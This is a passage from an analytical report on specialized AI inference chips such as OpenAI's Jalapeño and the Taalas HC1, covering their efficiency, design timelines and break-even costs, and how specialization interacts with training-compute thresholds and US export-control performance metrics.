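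Correcting the estimate by Liu and colleagues gives a similar result. They calculate that their hardwired version of GPT-OSS 120B would produce 36 tokens per joule, 1,047 times as many as an H100. In OpenAI's test of the same model, a GB200 processed 45 tokens per joule at its peak, and about one in nine of those was an output token. The hardwired design would therefore produce about 7 times as many output tokens per joule as the GB200, which produced about 5. It would produce 3.8 times as many as Jalapeño, which produces 9.5 on the same basis.

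### What a trillion parameters would need

Hardwired weights take up much more silicon than weights in external memory. The HC1 covers 815 mm², close to the largest chip a factory can print, and holds 8 billion parameters.

| Design | Process | Area per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| *The Immutable Tensor Architecture*, cautious estimate | 28 nm | 1,130 mm² |
| Taalas HC1 | 6 nm | 102 mm² |
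| Liu and colleagues' design | 5 nm | 110 mm² |
| Taalas HC2, if as large as the HC1 | Not stated | 41 mm² |

The three independent designs agree fairly well on chip area per parameter. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) assumes a less dense manufacturing process than 6 nm. By Fuchs and Wentzlaff's formula, a 6 nm chip of the same size would have about 15 times as many transistors. Dividing the paper's area estimate by 15 gives 75 mm² per billion parameters at 6 nm, not far below the HC1's figure.

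A model with a trillion parameters would need 125 chips like the HC1, or 50 of the HC2 if that chip reaches its target of 20 billion parameters. Each chip would hold a different part of the model and need its own wiring pattern. Stored as 4-bit numbers, the same model takes up 500 GB, which fits in the external memory of three Jalapeños, although a company would use more for speed.

Very large models usually activate only a small share of their parameters for each token, so most of a hardwired system would be idle if it served one request at a time. Fifty chips that each drew 200 watts, as the HC1 does, would use 10 kilowatts. To match Jalapeño's results per watt on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, they would have to generate about 20,000 tokens per second in total while processing eight times as many input tokens. The chips would probably need to work on different requests at the same time,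 like stations on an assembly line, and would need enough SRAM to hold all of those users' caches.

### What buyers have paid for

The two largest GPU makers have both paid for access to these designs. Nvidia made a deal worth about $20 billion with Groq in December 2025. CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) describes the deal as a licence for Groq's inference technology and reports that Nvidia presented a Groq 3 chip the following March.

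AMD announced in August 2026 that it would buy Taalas and completed the purchase on 17 November (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). The price is about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on conditions Taalas still has to meet. AMD plans to sell systems that combine Taalas's technology with its GPUs. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, expects GPUs to keep most of the AI chip market because they can adapt to new models (권, 2026, *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격*). AMD also agreed in July to build Cerebras chips into its systems.

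OpenAI has a contract with Cerebras for 750 megawatts of computing. SemiAnalysis' *Cerebras faster tokens please* attributes the demand to customers who choose to pay for faster versions of a model, now that AI companies sell the same model at several speeds. That demand could support specialized chips even if they cost more per token than a busy GPU, so deals like this one are weak evidence that the chips are more efficient.

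OpenAI's own chip will matter little until 2027. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026, and most of the scheduled output is due at the end of 2027, according to Shan and colleagues. OpenAI will keep buying chips from Nvidia, AMD and Cerebras.

### The gain at each step

These ranges combine the companies' results with the corrections above.

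| What the chip can no longer do well | Tokens per joule, with many users | Speed for one user | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train models (Jalapeño) | 1.5x to 1.9x over Blackwell, perhaps 1x to 1.5x over Rubin | 2.7x to 4.1x over Blackwell | OpenAI's tests, partly witnessed |
| Hold large models on a few chips (Groq, Cerebras) | No clear gain | 1.7x to 5.6x over Blackwell | Independent speed tests |
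| Run other architectures (Etched, Exstill) | About 1.25x with external memory, up to 70x for a small model held on the chip | Up to 110x over Blackwell | Energy estimates and a simulation |
| Run other models (Taalas HC1) | 4.6x to 6.5x over Blackwell, perhaps 2.5x to 4.5x over Rubin | 48x over Blackwell | Taalas's and Nvidia's own tests |

The estimated range for the HC1's advantage over Rubin assumes that Rubin's gain over Blackwell in text generation matches its gain in peak 4-bit arithmetic per watt, which is 1.4x to 1.8x. Part of that gain comes from Rubin's 3 nm process, so a hardwired chip built on the same process could recover some of its lead.

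## How long specialization takes and when it pays

A leading-edge AI chip usually takes two to three years to get from the start of design to large-scale use. AI tools are shortening the design work, but they can't shorten the months a chip spends in the factory. At current design costs, such a chip pays for itself only if it replaces hundreds of millions of dollars of computing a year.

### From first demand to large-scale use

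| Stage | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Demand becomes large enough | 3 years to several decades |
| Design, ending at tape-out | 9 to 24 months |
| Manufacture of the first chips | 3 to 6 months |
| Testing and corrected versions | 3 months to over 2 years |
| Software | 2 months to several years, partly in parallel |
| Volume production and replacement of older chips | 1 to 4 years |

Bitcoin started in January 2009, and the first ASIC projects followed in mid-2012. Demand for neural network chips took much longer to build. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) describes promising chips from the 1990s that soon disappeared because each new version cost too much and there were too few buyers. Google began work on its TPU in 2013, the year after AlexNet's success.

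Designing an ASIC from scratch typically takes one and a half to two years, according to Shilov (2026) in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor*. Engineers describe the circuit in a language called RTL, verify that it behaves correctly, and turn it into a physical layout. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) estimate in *The EDA Primer* that verification can take up to 70% of the total effort.

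The factory then needs three to four months to process the wafers, the silicon discs that it cuts into chips. Packaging and delivery take more time. OpenAI's Jalapeño reached tape-out in November 2025, and the account by Shan and colleagues implies that working chips arrived about six months later.

The first version of a chip rarely goes into production. Each correction requires new masks and another manufacturing run, and a second version of Jalapeño was already at the factory in August 2026. Corrections can continue for years. SemiAnalysis (2022) reported that Intel first switched on its Sapphire Rapids server processor in June 2020 and was still revising it two years later.

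Software can adapt to new hardware quickly when one company controls both. OpenAI hadn't originally planned to support three models on its Jalapeño chip, but it got them running well in less than two months. By contrast, developers across the industry took three to four years to adopt new number formats.

The average Bitcoin machine in use in 2024 was about as efficient as the best model of 2020. How quickly new hardware replaces old depends on how fast the installed stock grows. A company that buys the same number of chips every year and keeps each for five years replaces a fifth of its stock annually. If its stock doubles every year instead, at least half of its chips are less than a year old.

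### Comparing the fastest schedules

OpenAI (2026) says Jalapeño's nine months to tape-out may be the fastest development cycle for an advanced high-performance ASIC. *Bitcoin ASIC in Chips-to-$ Race* (Merritt, 2014) reports that the startup CoinTerra needed eight months for its 28 nm mining chip. ASICMiner needed seven and a half for a simpler chip, but the three schedules end at different points.

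| Chip | Counted from | Counted to | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinTerra, 28 nm | Start of design | First system shipped | 8 |
| First TPU, 28 nm | Start of design | Running in data centres | 15 |
| Jalapeño, 3 nm | Start of design | Tape-out | 9 |
| Jalapeño, 3 nm | First hiring | Tape-out | 16 |
| Jalapeño, 3 nm | Start of design | Planned first use, end of 2026 | 22 |

Jalapeño takes 22 months, compared with 15 for the first TPU when both are counted the same way. This is still fast, because Jalapeño is a far more complex chip, with stacked memory and links that can join 2,048 chips into one system.

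The start date is also uncertain. Nine months before tape-out was February 2025, but Shan and colleagues date the start of design work to mid-2024. In early 2025, TechSpot reported that OpenAI would send a design to the manufacturer TSMC within months. That design may have been an earlier one, or the nine-month figure may exclude much of the preparation.

These projects also give too favourable a picture, because all of them produced a working chip. Butterfly Labs delivered its mining chips up to a year late. Shan and colleagues write that Meta's and Microsoft's AI chip programs have struggled to make progress, although both companies started well before OpenAI.

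### What AI contributes to chip design

OpenAI reports that its models helped engineers explore alternative circuits and shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying them. It also told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance cut the area of the matrix units by 10% and the area of the vector units, which handle other arithmetic, by 8%. Even if matrix units filled the whole chip, a 10% saving would make room for only 11% more of them.

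AI's effect on the schedule is harder to judge. Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that OpenAI halved the usual development time, which fits the comparison between Jalapeño's nine months and the 18 months at the lower end of Shilov's range. But nobody designed the same chip without AI for comparison, so AI's share of the nine months saved is unknown. Shilov notes that OpenAI's partner Broadcom saved time by reusing existing logic, and Shan and colleagues also credit a large budget, pragmatic decisions and a strong team.

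The evidence is better for software, because OpenAI compared AI-written programs directly with ones its own experts wrote. For selected parts of the GPT-OSS model, the AI-written versions ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast. Shan and colleagues also saw Jalapeño's throughput more than double at some speeds in under two weeks of software work.

Vendors of design software make larger claims. In July 2026, Synopsys presented a verification agent that it said could produce checked RTL up to 50 times faster (Burke 2026, *Synopsys, Cadence, and Siemens Take Agentic Chip Design Autonomous at DAC*). Synopsys is also working with OpenAI on a model that operates chip-design tools (Uko 2026, *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*). The agents from all three big vendors still depend on the older tools (Downing 2026, *The state of agentic AI in chip design tools in 2026*).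 An agent can write tests quickly, but a full set of simulations for a complex chip still takes thousands of processor-hours.

Suppose the 50x claim held for all verification, and verification took 70% of an 18-month design. The design would then take 5.7 months. Jalapeño needs another 13 months from tape-out to its planned first use, and even instant design would not shorten that. The whole project would therefore take 19 months instead of 31, which is only 1.7 times as fast.

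AI could shorten those 13 months by catching more errors before tape-out, since each avoided correction saves at least one trip through the factory. It can't speed up the factory's processing steps, and it does little to shorten the wait for electricity or manufacturing capacity.

Companies may also use AI tools to design more complicated chips instead of finishing sooner. Wong and colleagues estimate that chip complexity grows by about 50% a year and designers' productivity by 20%. At those rates, a new chip takes 25% more engineering effort each year, and AI tools have to offset that increase before schedules get shorter.

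### The break-even rule

Non-recurring engineering cost (NRE) is the one-time cost of designing a chip and making its masks. Specialization pays if:

yearly cost of the computation × fraction saved × useful life in years > NRE

The yearly cost is what the work would cost on existing hardware, including electricity. A chip that cuts this cost to a half saves 50%, to a tenth saves 90%, and to a thousandth saves 99.9%. Beyond a tenfold gain, further gains save little more, so a cheaper design on an older manufacturing process can be the better choice.

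*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) works out this trade-off in detail and recommends a "two-for-two" rule, which is a simple case of the formula. If a year of the computation costs twice the NRE and the new chip halves that cost, the savings equal the NRE after one year.

The paper's model of non-recurring engineering (NRE) costs adds up wages, design software, licensed circuits, packaging and masks at 2016 prices. The table shows the results for Bitcoin chips, compared with mining on a 28 nm GPU. The last column shows the total the miner would otherwise spend on GPUs over the hardware's life. The range for 65 nm is calculated from the paper's figures.

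| Process | Masks | Total NRE | Cost reduction | Best choice if GPUs would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | $105,000 | $602,000 | 31x | $0.9 million to $10.6 million |
| 65 nm | $700,000 | $1.2 million | 255x | $50 million to $300 million |
| 28 nm | $2.3 million | $2.8 million | 800x | $1.9 billion to $5.6 billion |
| 16 nm | $5.7 million | $6.5 million | 1,700x | Over $5.6 billion |

Take a miner who spends $1 million a year on GPUs and switches to a 180 nm chip. The chip saves 97% of the cost, and Xie and colleagues assume a useful life of 18 months for such chips:

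$1 million × 0.97 × 1.5 = $1.45 million saved, against an NRE of $0.6 million

A 16 nm chip would save almost the full $1.5 million but cost $6.5 million to develop, for a loss of about $5 million.

Real projects can cost less than the model estimates. *ASIC Development Costs are Lower Than You Think* (mrb, 2013) quotes the company behind ASICMiner, which put the cost of a 130 nm chip at about $150,000, including a small first batch. The model estimates $790,000 for the same process. It assumes San Diego wages, while ASICMiner worked in China, and mrb stresses that a mining chip is about as simple as an ASIC gets.

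### Why AI chips need an expensive process

Bitcoin mining chips can use an old manufacturing process because the gain from their design is so large. In the model by Khazraee and colleagues, moving back from 16 nm to 28 nm more than doubles the energy per operation. A mining chip with a gain in the hundreds would still have a large advantage after that loss. An AI chip that beats the best GPU by 1.5x would lose its whole advantage, so its designers have to pay for a leading process.

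A large 2 nm chip costs about $725 million to design if a company develops every part itself, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Most companies spend less, because startups license parts and large companies reuse their own. Masks are a small share of the total. For a 3 nm chip, they cost more than $20 million, according to HCLTech's *Generative AI and custom silicon*.

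With $725 million as a cautious figure, the rule gives the following minimum yearly spending on GPUs.

| Cost reduction compared with GPUs | Fraction saved | Useful for 1 year | Useful for 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 20% | $3.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 1.5x | 33% | $2.2 billion | $725 million |
| 2.5x | 60% | $1.2 billion | $400 million |

The 2.5x row matches the price advantage of Amazon's Trainium2 over Nvidia's GB200. Most of that advantage comes from Nvidia's profit margin rather than from specialization, but the buyer saves the same amount either way.

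The largest AI companies pass this test easily. Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022 had a release price of $34,000, according to Epoch AI, so $725 million would have bought about 21,000 of them. Frontier projects use tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. OpenAI's next goal for Jalapeño is 100 megawatts. Since 128 chips and their host computers draw about 160 kilowatts, that is enough power for 80,000 chips, and an NRE of $725 million would add about $9,000 to the cost of each. OpenAI's agreement with Broadcom covers 10 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), which would be enough for 8 million chips. If they all used a single design, the NRE would add $90 to the cost of each, but the agreement will cover several designs, each with its own NRE.

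The rule can mislead if the designer compares the new chip with today's GPUs instead of those that will be on sale when it arrives. At the recent growth rate of 49% a year in performance per dollar, a 2.5x lead disappears in 2.3 years, about as long as a chip takes to develop. Jalapeño probably has a smaller lead over Rubin, which began shipping first, than over Blackwell.

### Limits on a fast switch

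A company with a finished chip design still competes with Nvidia for supplies. Jalapeño and Nvidia's Rubin both need TSMC's 3 nm process, HBM4 memory and CoWoS, a packaging method that mounts the processor and its memory on a shared base.

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in 2026 that advanced factory capacity was "about three times short" of AI demand, according to the small website Live in the Future. Another small site, siliconeposh, reports that TSMC plans to expand 2 nm capacity by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. At that pace, tripling capacity would take about two years, even if demand stopped growing. Both figures are second-hand and may be imprecise.

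Custom chips don't necessarily make better use of wafer capacity. A Rubin compute die has 30% higher peak 4-bit throughput than Jalapeño's die, which is similar in size, so a buyer who switched to Jalapeño would need more wafers for the same peak speed.

Packaging may limit supply even more than wafers do, and siliconeposh calls CoWoS, a packaging technology, the main bottleneck for AI chips. Hardwired chips like Taalas's don't need stacked memory but use far more silicon, so they would ease the memory shortage and worsen the wafer shortage.

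Specialization helps most when electricity is the limiting resource. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI is short of data-centre power, not money or floor space. Getting a grid connection often takes longer than putting up a building or obtaining chips, so some operators generate electricity on site with gas turbines. A data centre with a fixed power supply can do 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work if it replaces its Blackwell chips with Jalapeño, but it gains this capacity only as fast as the new chips arrive.

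More companies are looking into designing their own chips. Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it was doing so, Axios reported. New designers give buyers more choice, but the total number of chips can't grow faster than the supply of wafers, memory and packaging.

### When the algorithms change

A specialized chip loses its value if developers stop using the calculations it does well. Hooker argues that chips also influence which calculations developers use. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if another idea is better.

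Neural networks were held back for decades because CPUs handled large matrix multiplications poorly. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognized cats. A year later, another team did the same task with four GPUs and two CPU cores.

Hooker's more recent example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. It runs reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, because it relies on operations other than standard matrix multiplication, and this made it expensive to develop further. Hooker acknowledges that nobody can tell how well such an idea would have done on suitable chips.

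Researchers favour ideas that run fast on the chips they have, an effect known as the hardware lottery. The next popular model will therefore probably run well on those chips too, which reduces the risk that an owner's chips become obsolete. But researchers may miss better methods as a result.

The main argument against worrying that specialized chips will become obsolete is that the basic calculations in AI have changed little. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is still the basis of leading language models. In 2020 Hooker doubted that neural networks could keep growing, but developers have continued to make them larger.

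The details change more often. According to Shan and colleagues, the balance between reading and writing text shifted when models began to reason at length and work as agents. OpenAI therefore chose one general chip for both jobs instead of a separate chip for each. OpenAI still has to write new low-level programs for each family of models.

Hooker cites a rule that hardware is viable only if it stays in use for more than three years. Design can take up to two years, so the calculations a chip is designed for have to remain useful for about five years after the project starts. Matrix multiplication has easily met that condition, and so has the basic form of the transformer.

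Individual models don't last nearly as long. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing Jalapeño with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark. By August its engineers were using the newer GPT-Astra to program the chip, which had not yet entered service. Taalas announced its HC1 in February 2026, 19 months after Meta released the Llama model built into it.

A short-lived chip can still pay if its one-time engineering cost is low. Taalas, for example, only has to change two layers of wiring for a new model. Suppose adapting the chip costs $10 million, a company spends $100 million a year running the model on GPUs, and the hardwired chip halves that cost. If the model stays in use for a year and the chips take six months to make and test, they save $25 million in the remaining six months. With a GPU bill of $20 million a year, they would save only $5 million, less than the cost of adapting the chip. The halved cost has to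 include the price of the chips, which are worth almost nothing once the company retires the model.

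## What specialization does to compute thresholds

Specialized chips make it cheaper to reach a legal limit on training compute, but they don't change how many operations a given training run takes, so a law with a fixed limit still covers the same models. More developers can afford to train one, however. Limits on chips and data centres are less robust to specialization. Under the formula in US export rules, OpenAI's Jalapeño, an inference chip, scores 3.4 times as high as an H100. The Taalas HC1 scores about a seventh as high as an H100, although it runs its one built-in model dozens of times as fast for a single user.

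### What the limits apply to

As of December 2026, the main limits in EU and US law apply to the total operations in a training run, the performance of one chip, and the combined performance of a data centre. Total processing performance (TPP) is a measure of chip speed, explained in the section on single chips below.

| Quantity | Law | Limit | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Regulators presume systemic risk |
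| Training run | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Developers have transparency and reporting duties |
| One chip | US export rules | 4,800 TPP, or less for a dense chip | Exporters need a licence for many countries |
| Data centre | US export rules since November 2026 | 12 million TPP for customers from China and certain other countries | Exporters need a licence for the chips |

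A developer can contest the EU presumption, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

California's law, in effect since 1 January 2026, sets its compute threshold in "integer or floating-point operations" and counts those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Orrick, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025). New York's governor signed an amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026 that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The bill text (New York State Senate, 2026) has the same threshold and the same rule on later training.

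Two earlier US measures no longer apply. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Earlier that month, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which covered large chip clusters and the weights of some advanced models. In May 2025 the Bureau announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed most of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

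### What it costs to cross the line

Training a transformer takes roughly 6 operations per parameter for each token, of which 2 process the token and about 4 work out how to adjust the parameters. A model that uses 1 trillion parameters for each token and trains on 16.7 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁶ operations on any chip.

The chip determines what those operations cost. Suppose it does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's 16-bit peak, and rents for $2 an hour:

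10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

69 million × $2 ≈ $140 million

The next table repeats the calculation for chips that do more operations per dollar. The chip counts assume that the whole gain comes from faster chips at the same hourly price, and the last column is a rough judgment.

| Gain | Cost of 10²⁶ | Cost of 10²⁵ | Chips for 10²⁶ in 100 days | Who could afford 10²⁶ |
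|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $140 million | $14 million | 29,000 | Large AI and technology companies, some governments |
| 2x | $70 million | $7 million | 14,500 | Also well-funded startups |
| 10x | $14 million | $1.4 million | 2,900 | Also many mid-sized companies and national research programmes |
| 100x | $1.4 million | $140,000 | 290 | Also small companies and university groups |

These costs cover only the final run. Staff, data and failed experiments cost extra, so a newcomer would need considerably more money than the amounts in the table.

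A company can already gain 2x by avoiding Nvidia's profit margin or by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training. Specialization alone is very unlikely to bring a 10x gain over today's AI chips. At the recent rate of 49% a year, improvements from all sources combined would take about six years to reach 10x and nearly twelve to reach 100x.

When operations get cheaper, more developers can afford a given level of capability, and developers with a fixed budget can reach greater capability. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* calls these the access effect and the performance effect. A fixed compute threshold covers both newcomers that have just reached 10²⁶ operations and leaders that are far past it.

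But the newcomer may have fewer duties. California's requirement to disclose a safety framework applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and New York uses the same revenue test. Under the New York bill, a smaller developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations still has to publish a basic report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It doesn't have to write a framework for managing catastrophic risk or send the state summaries of its risk assessments. Few companies below the revenue cutoff will train a model this large at $140 million per run, but many could if a run cost $14 million, and the lighter duties would then cover a growing share of powerful models.

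A limit stated in dollars would exempt those models entirely. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, initially covered models above 10²⁶ operations only if the computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, according to a bill analysis from the California Assembly. The bill would have covered the run in the example at $140 million and exempted it at $70 million, even though the model would be the same. New York's original RAISE Act also had a $100 million test, which the 2026 amendments removed.

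Specialization could also bring more companies under the EU rules for modified models. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a company that modifies someone else's model can become responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't estimate the original compute and the model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP. That much compute costs about $4.6 million in the example and would cost $460,000 after a 10x gain.

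Running a finished model for users doesn't add to any of these training totals. Models that reason at length often give better answers when they generate more text, and inference chips make that text cheaper to produce. A developer can therefore use better inference hardware to make a system more capable without raising its training total.

### Does a 4-bit operation count as one operation?

Under the wording of the EU's AI Act and the California and New York laws, an operation counts the same regardless of how many bits its numbers have. The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers, whatever their length, and the two state definitions don't mention length either. The state definitions also include integer arithmetic, which the AI Act's leaves out, so a developer who trained partly in 8-bit integers could argue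 that those operations don't count in the EU.

Counting all operations equally, whatever their precision, makes sense for a training run. If 4-bit training works as well as 16-bit training, the same number of operations produces an equally capable model. A law that weighted operations by bit length would let the developer report only a quarter of the total for the 4-bit model. However, if the developer needs extra operations to make up for rounding errors, equal counting gives a higher total for the same capability.

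The number format matters when a developer or an outsider estimates the total. The guidelines of the European Commission (2025) have an annex on training compute. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, developers may either track their GPU use or calculate the operations from the model's architecture, with an error of at most 30%. An estimate from GPU use works like this:

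operations = chips × seconds × peak speed × share of peak achieved

In 16-bit arithmetic, 20,000 H100s running for 100 days at 35% of their peak do 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the limit in California and New York. In 8-bit arithmetic at the same 35%, they do 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above it. An inspector who knew only the number of chips and the length of the run couldn't tell whether the model exceeded the limit. The formula based on parameters and tokens avoids this problem because it gives the same result for every number format.

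EU regulators take the original model's compute into account when they classify a quantized version, which stores the parameters in fewer bits, or a distilled one, which learned to imitate a larger model. The same reasoning would apply to a compressed model built into a chip like the HC1.

### How export rules rate one chip

US export rules do weight operations by their length. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives this formula:

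TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

The factor of 2 matches the way datasheets count a multiply-and-add as two operations. TPP is therefore a chip's advertised speed in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity, multiplied by the number of bits in the format. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result applies. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic in square millimetres.

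For an H100 with an area of 814 mm², the calculation is:

- 16-bit: 990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP
- 8-bit: 2,000 × 8 = 16,000 TPP
- Performance density: 16,000 / 814 ≈ 20

The stricter controls apply to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The H100 is far above both limits. The density test stops manufacturers from avoiding the rules by selling four small chips instead of one large one. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of only 4,000, but its density would still be 20, so the stricter controls would still apply. A second tier covers somewhat weaker chips, with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

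Chip designers have repeatedly worked around these limits. The first version of the rules, from October 2022, applied only to chips with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia sold versions with slower links in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced those criteria with the current ones. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the H20, which does 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 put it just below the second tier.

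TPP does not measure memory bandwidth, which can matter more than processing speed. The H20's memory delivers 4 trillion bytes per second, compared with 3.4 trillion for the H100 version in the earlier examples. For one user of a 70-billion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter, memory limits the H20 to 57 tokens per second and the H100 to 49. The H20 is therefore slightly faster at this task, with 15% of the H100's TPP. The US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025.

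The written rules have since added a limit on memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 billion bytes per second. Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. Licence applications for faster chips face a presumption of denial. Exporters must also have an independent US laboratory test the chips, and shipments to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.

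### Testing the formula on inference chips

The export rules cover ASICs, TPUs and processors that compute inside their memory, as well as GPUs. They don't exempt chips that can run models but not train them.

| Chip | Number format | Trillion operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8-bit | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 4-bit | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| Jalapeño | 8-bit | 3,400 | 27,200 |
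| Jalapeño | 4-bit | 13,400 | 53,600 |
| Taalas HC1 | 8-bit (assumed) | 271 | 2,170 |

Multiplying by the bit length cancels the H100's extra speed on short numbers. But Jalapeño is four times as fast in 4 bits as in 8, so its 4-bit mode doubles its rating. Tom's Hardware notes that this 4-bit format may not be precise enough for training. The rules rate Jalapeño almost as highly as Blackwell Ultra because of a mode that is useful mainly for inference. That is a flaw if the rules are meant only to limit training abroad, but a high rating is appropriate if they are also meant to limit how many AI systems a rival can run.

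The HC1's rating is an estimate. The chip generates 16,960 tokens per second and needs about 2 operations per token for each of its 8 billion parameters, so it does about 271 trillion operations per second. If the numbers it multiplies are at most 8 bits long, its TPP is 2,170 and its density, over 815 mm², is 2.7, so it would fall just outside both tiers. If they are 16 bits long, its TPP is 4,340 and its density is 5.3, which would put it in the second tier. The true rating could be higher, because the formula uses a chip's theoretical peak and parts of the HC1 may be idle when it serves one user.

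It is also unclear what counts as a multiplication on such a chip. In the hardwired design by Liu and colleagues, 16 multipliers do the work of 2,880. An official who counted multiplications on the chip would get a TPP 180 times lower than one who counted those in the model.

The HC1's estimated TPP of 2,170 is far too low for the amount of inference it does. A busy Blackwell GPU generates only slightly more tokens per second from the same model, yet its TPP is at least 16 times as high. The limit on DRAM bandwidth doesn't correct for this, because the HC1 keeps its model in on-chip memory. TPP also overstates the chip's training capacity, which is zero because nobody can train a new model on it.

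A separate rule for chip factories could still restrict a hardwired chip like the HC1. A factory must presume that an advanced chip falls under the strict controls unless an approved or authorized designer certifies a lower rating, or the chip has fewer than about 30 billion transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's formula gives around 77 billion for a chip of the HC1's size and process. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways for other designers' chips to avoid the presumption. An approved designer could still use the TPP formula to show that a hardwired chip is below the limits.

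Export officials have had to replace an outdated formula before. Until 2006 they rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) concluded that this measure was "unable to keep up with advances in computer architecture technology". The old measure gave similar ratings to systems built from cheap, widely available processors and to specially ordered supercomputers. The replacement counted only arithmetic on numbers of at least 64 bits, which AI chips barely use.

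### Clusters and H100-equivalents

Under the newest limit, in force since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is meant to stop customers from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

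About 750 H100s, 224 Jalapeños or 200 Blackwell Ultras reach the threshold. Operators have to count linked data centres together, so they can't avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between buildings. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and the counting method before the consultation closes in January 2027.

Adding up TPP across many chips also adds up the formula's errors. About 5,500 HC1s would reach 12 million TPP and generate 94 million tokens per second, 17 to 25 times as many as the 200 to 300 busy Blackwell GPUs with the same total TPP. If the HC1 falls outside the chip controls, the data-centre limit doesn't apply to it.

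Some proposals state limits in H100-equivalents instead. For example, a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would require monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. A chip's value in H100-equivalents depends on which of its properties is compared with the H100's.

| Compared with one H100 | Blackwell Ultra | Jalapeño | HC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, each chip in its fastest format | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.14 |
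| TPP | 3.8 | 3.4 | 0.14 |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4 | 4.5 | No external memory |
| Speed for one user of Llama 3.1 8B | | | About 40 |
| Training new models | About 2.5 | Little or none | None |

The training figure for Blackwell Ultra is its advantage in peak 16-bit speed. The figure of 40 is the HC1's actual speed divided by 425 tokens per second, the most an H100's memory allows with 8-bit parameters.

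Sixteen H100-equivalents could thus mean three Jalapeños or any number of them. The 2023 executive order had a similar problem, because its threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second didn't specify a number format. A cluster needed about 100,000 H100s to reach it in 16-bit arithmetic but about 50,000 in 8-bit. Four of OpenAI's planned 2,048-chip Jalapeño systems would reach it in 4-bit arithmetic, although the order referred to capacity for training.

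A limit on training capacity would work better if it used measured speed on a standard training task, on which the HC1 would score zero. A limit on how much AI a data centre can run would need a separate measure, such as tokens per second on several standard models. These ratings would take more effort to produce than TPP, which officials can read off a datasheet before the first chip ships, and a chip's result could improve with every software update.

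### A first filter or a poor guide to risk

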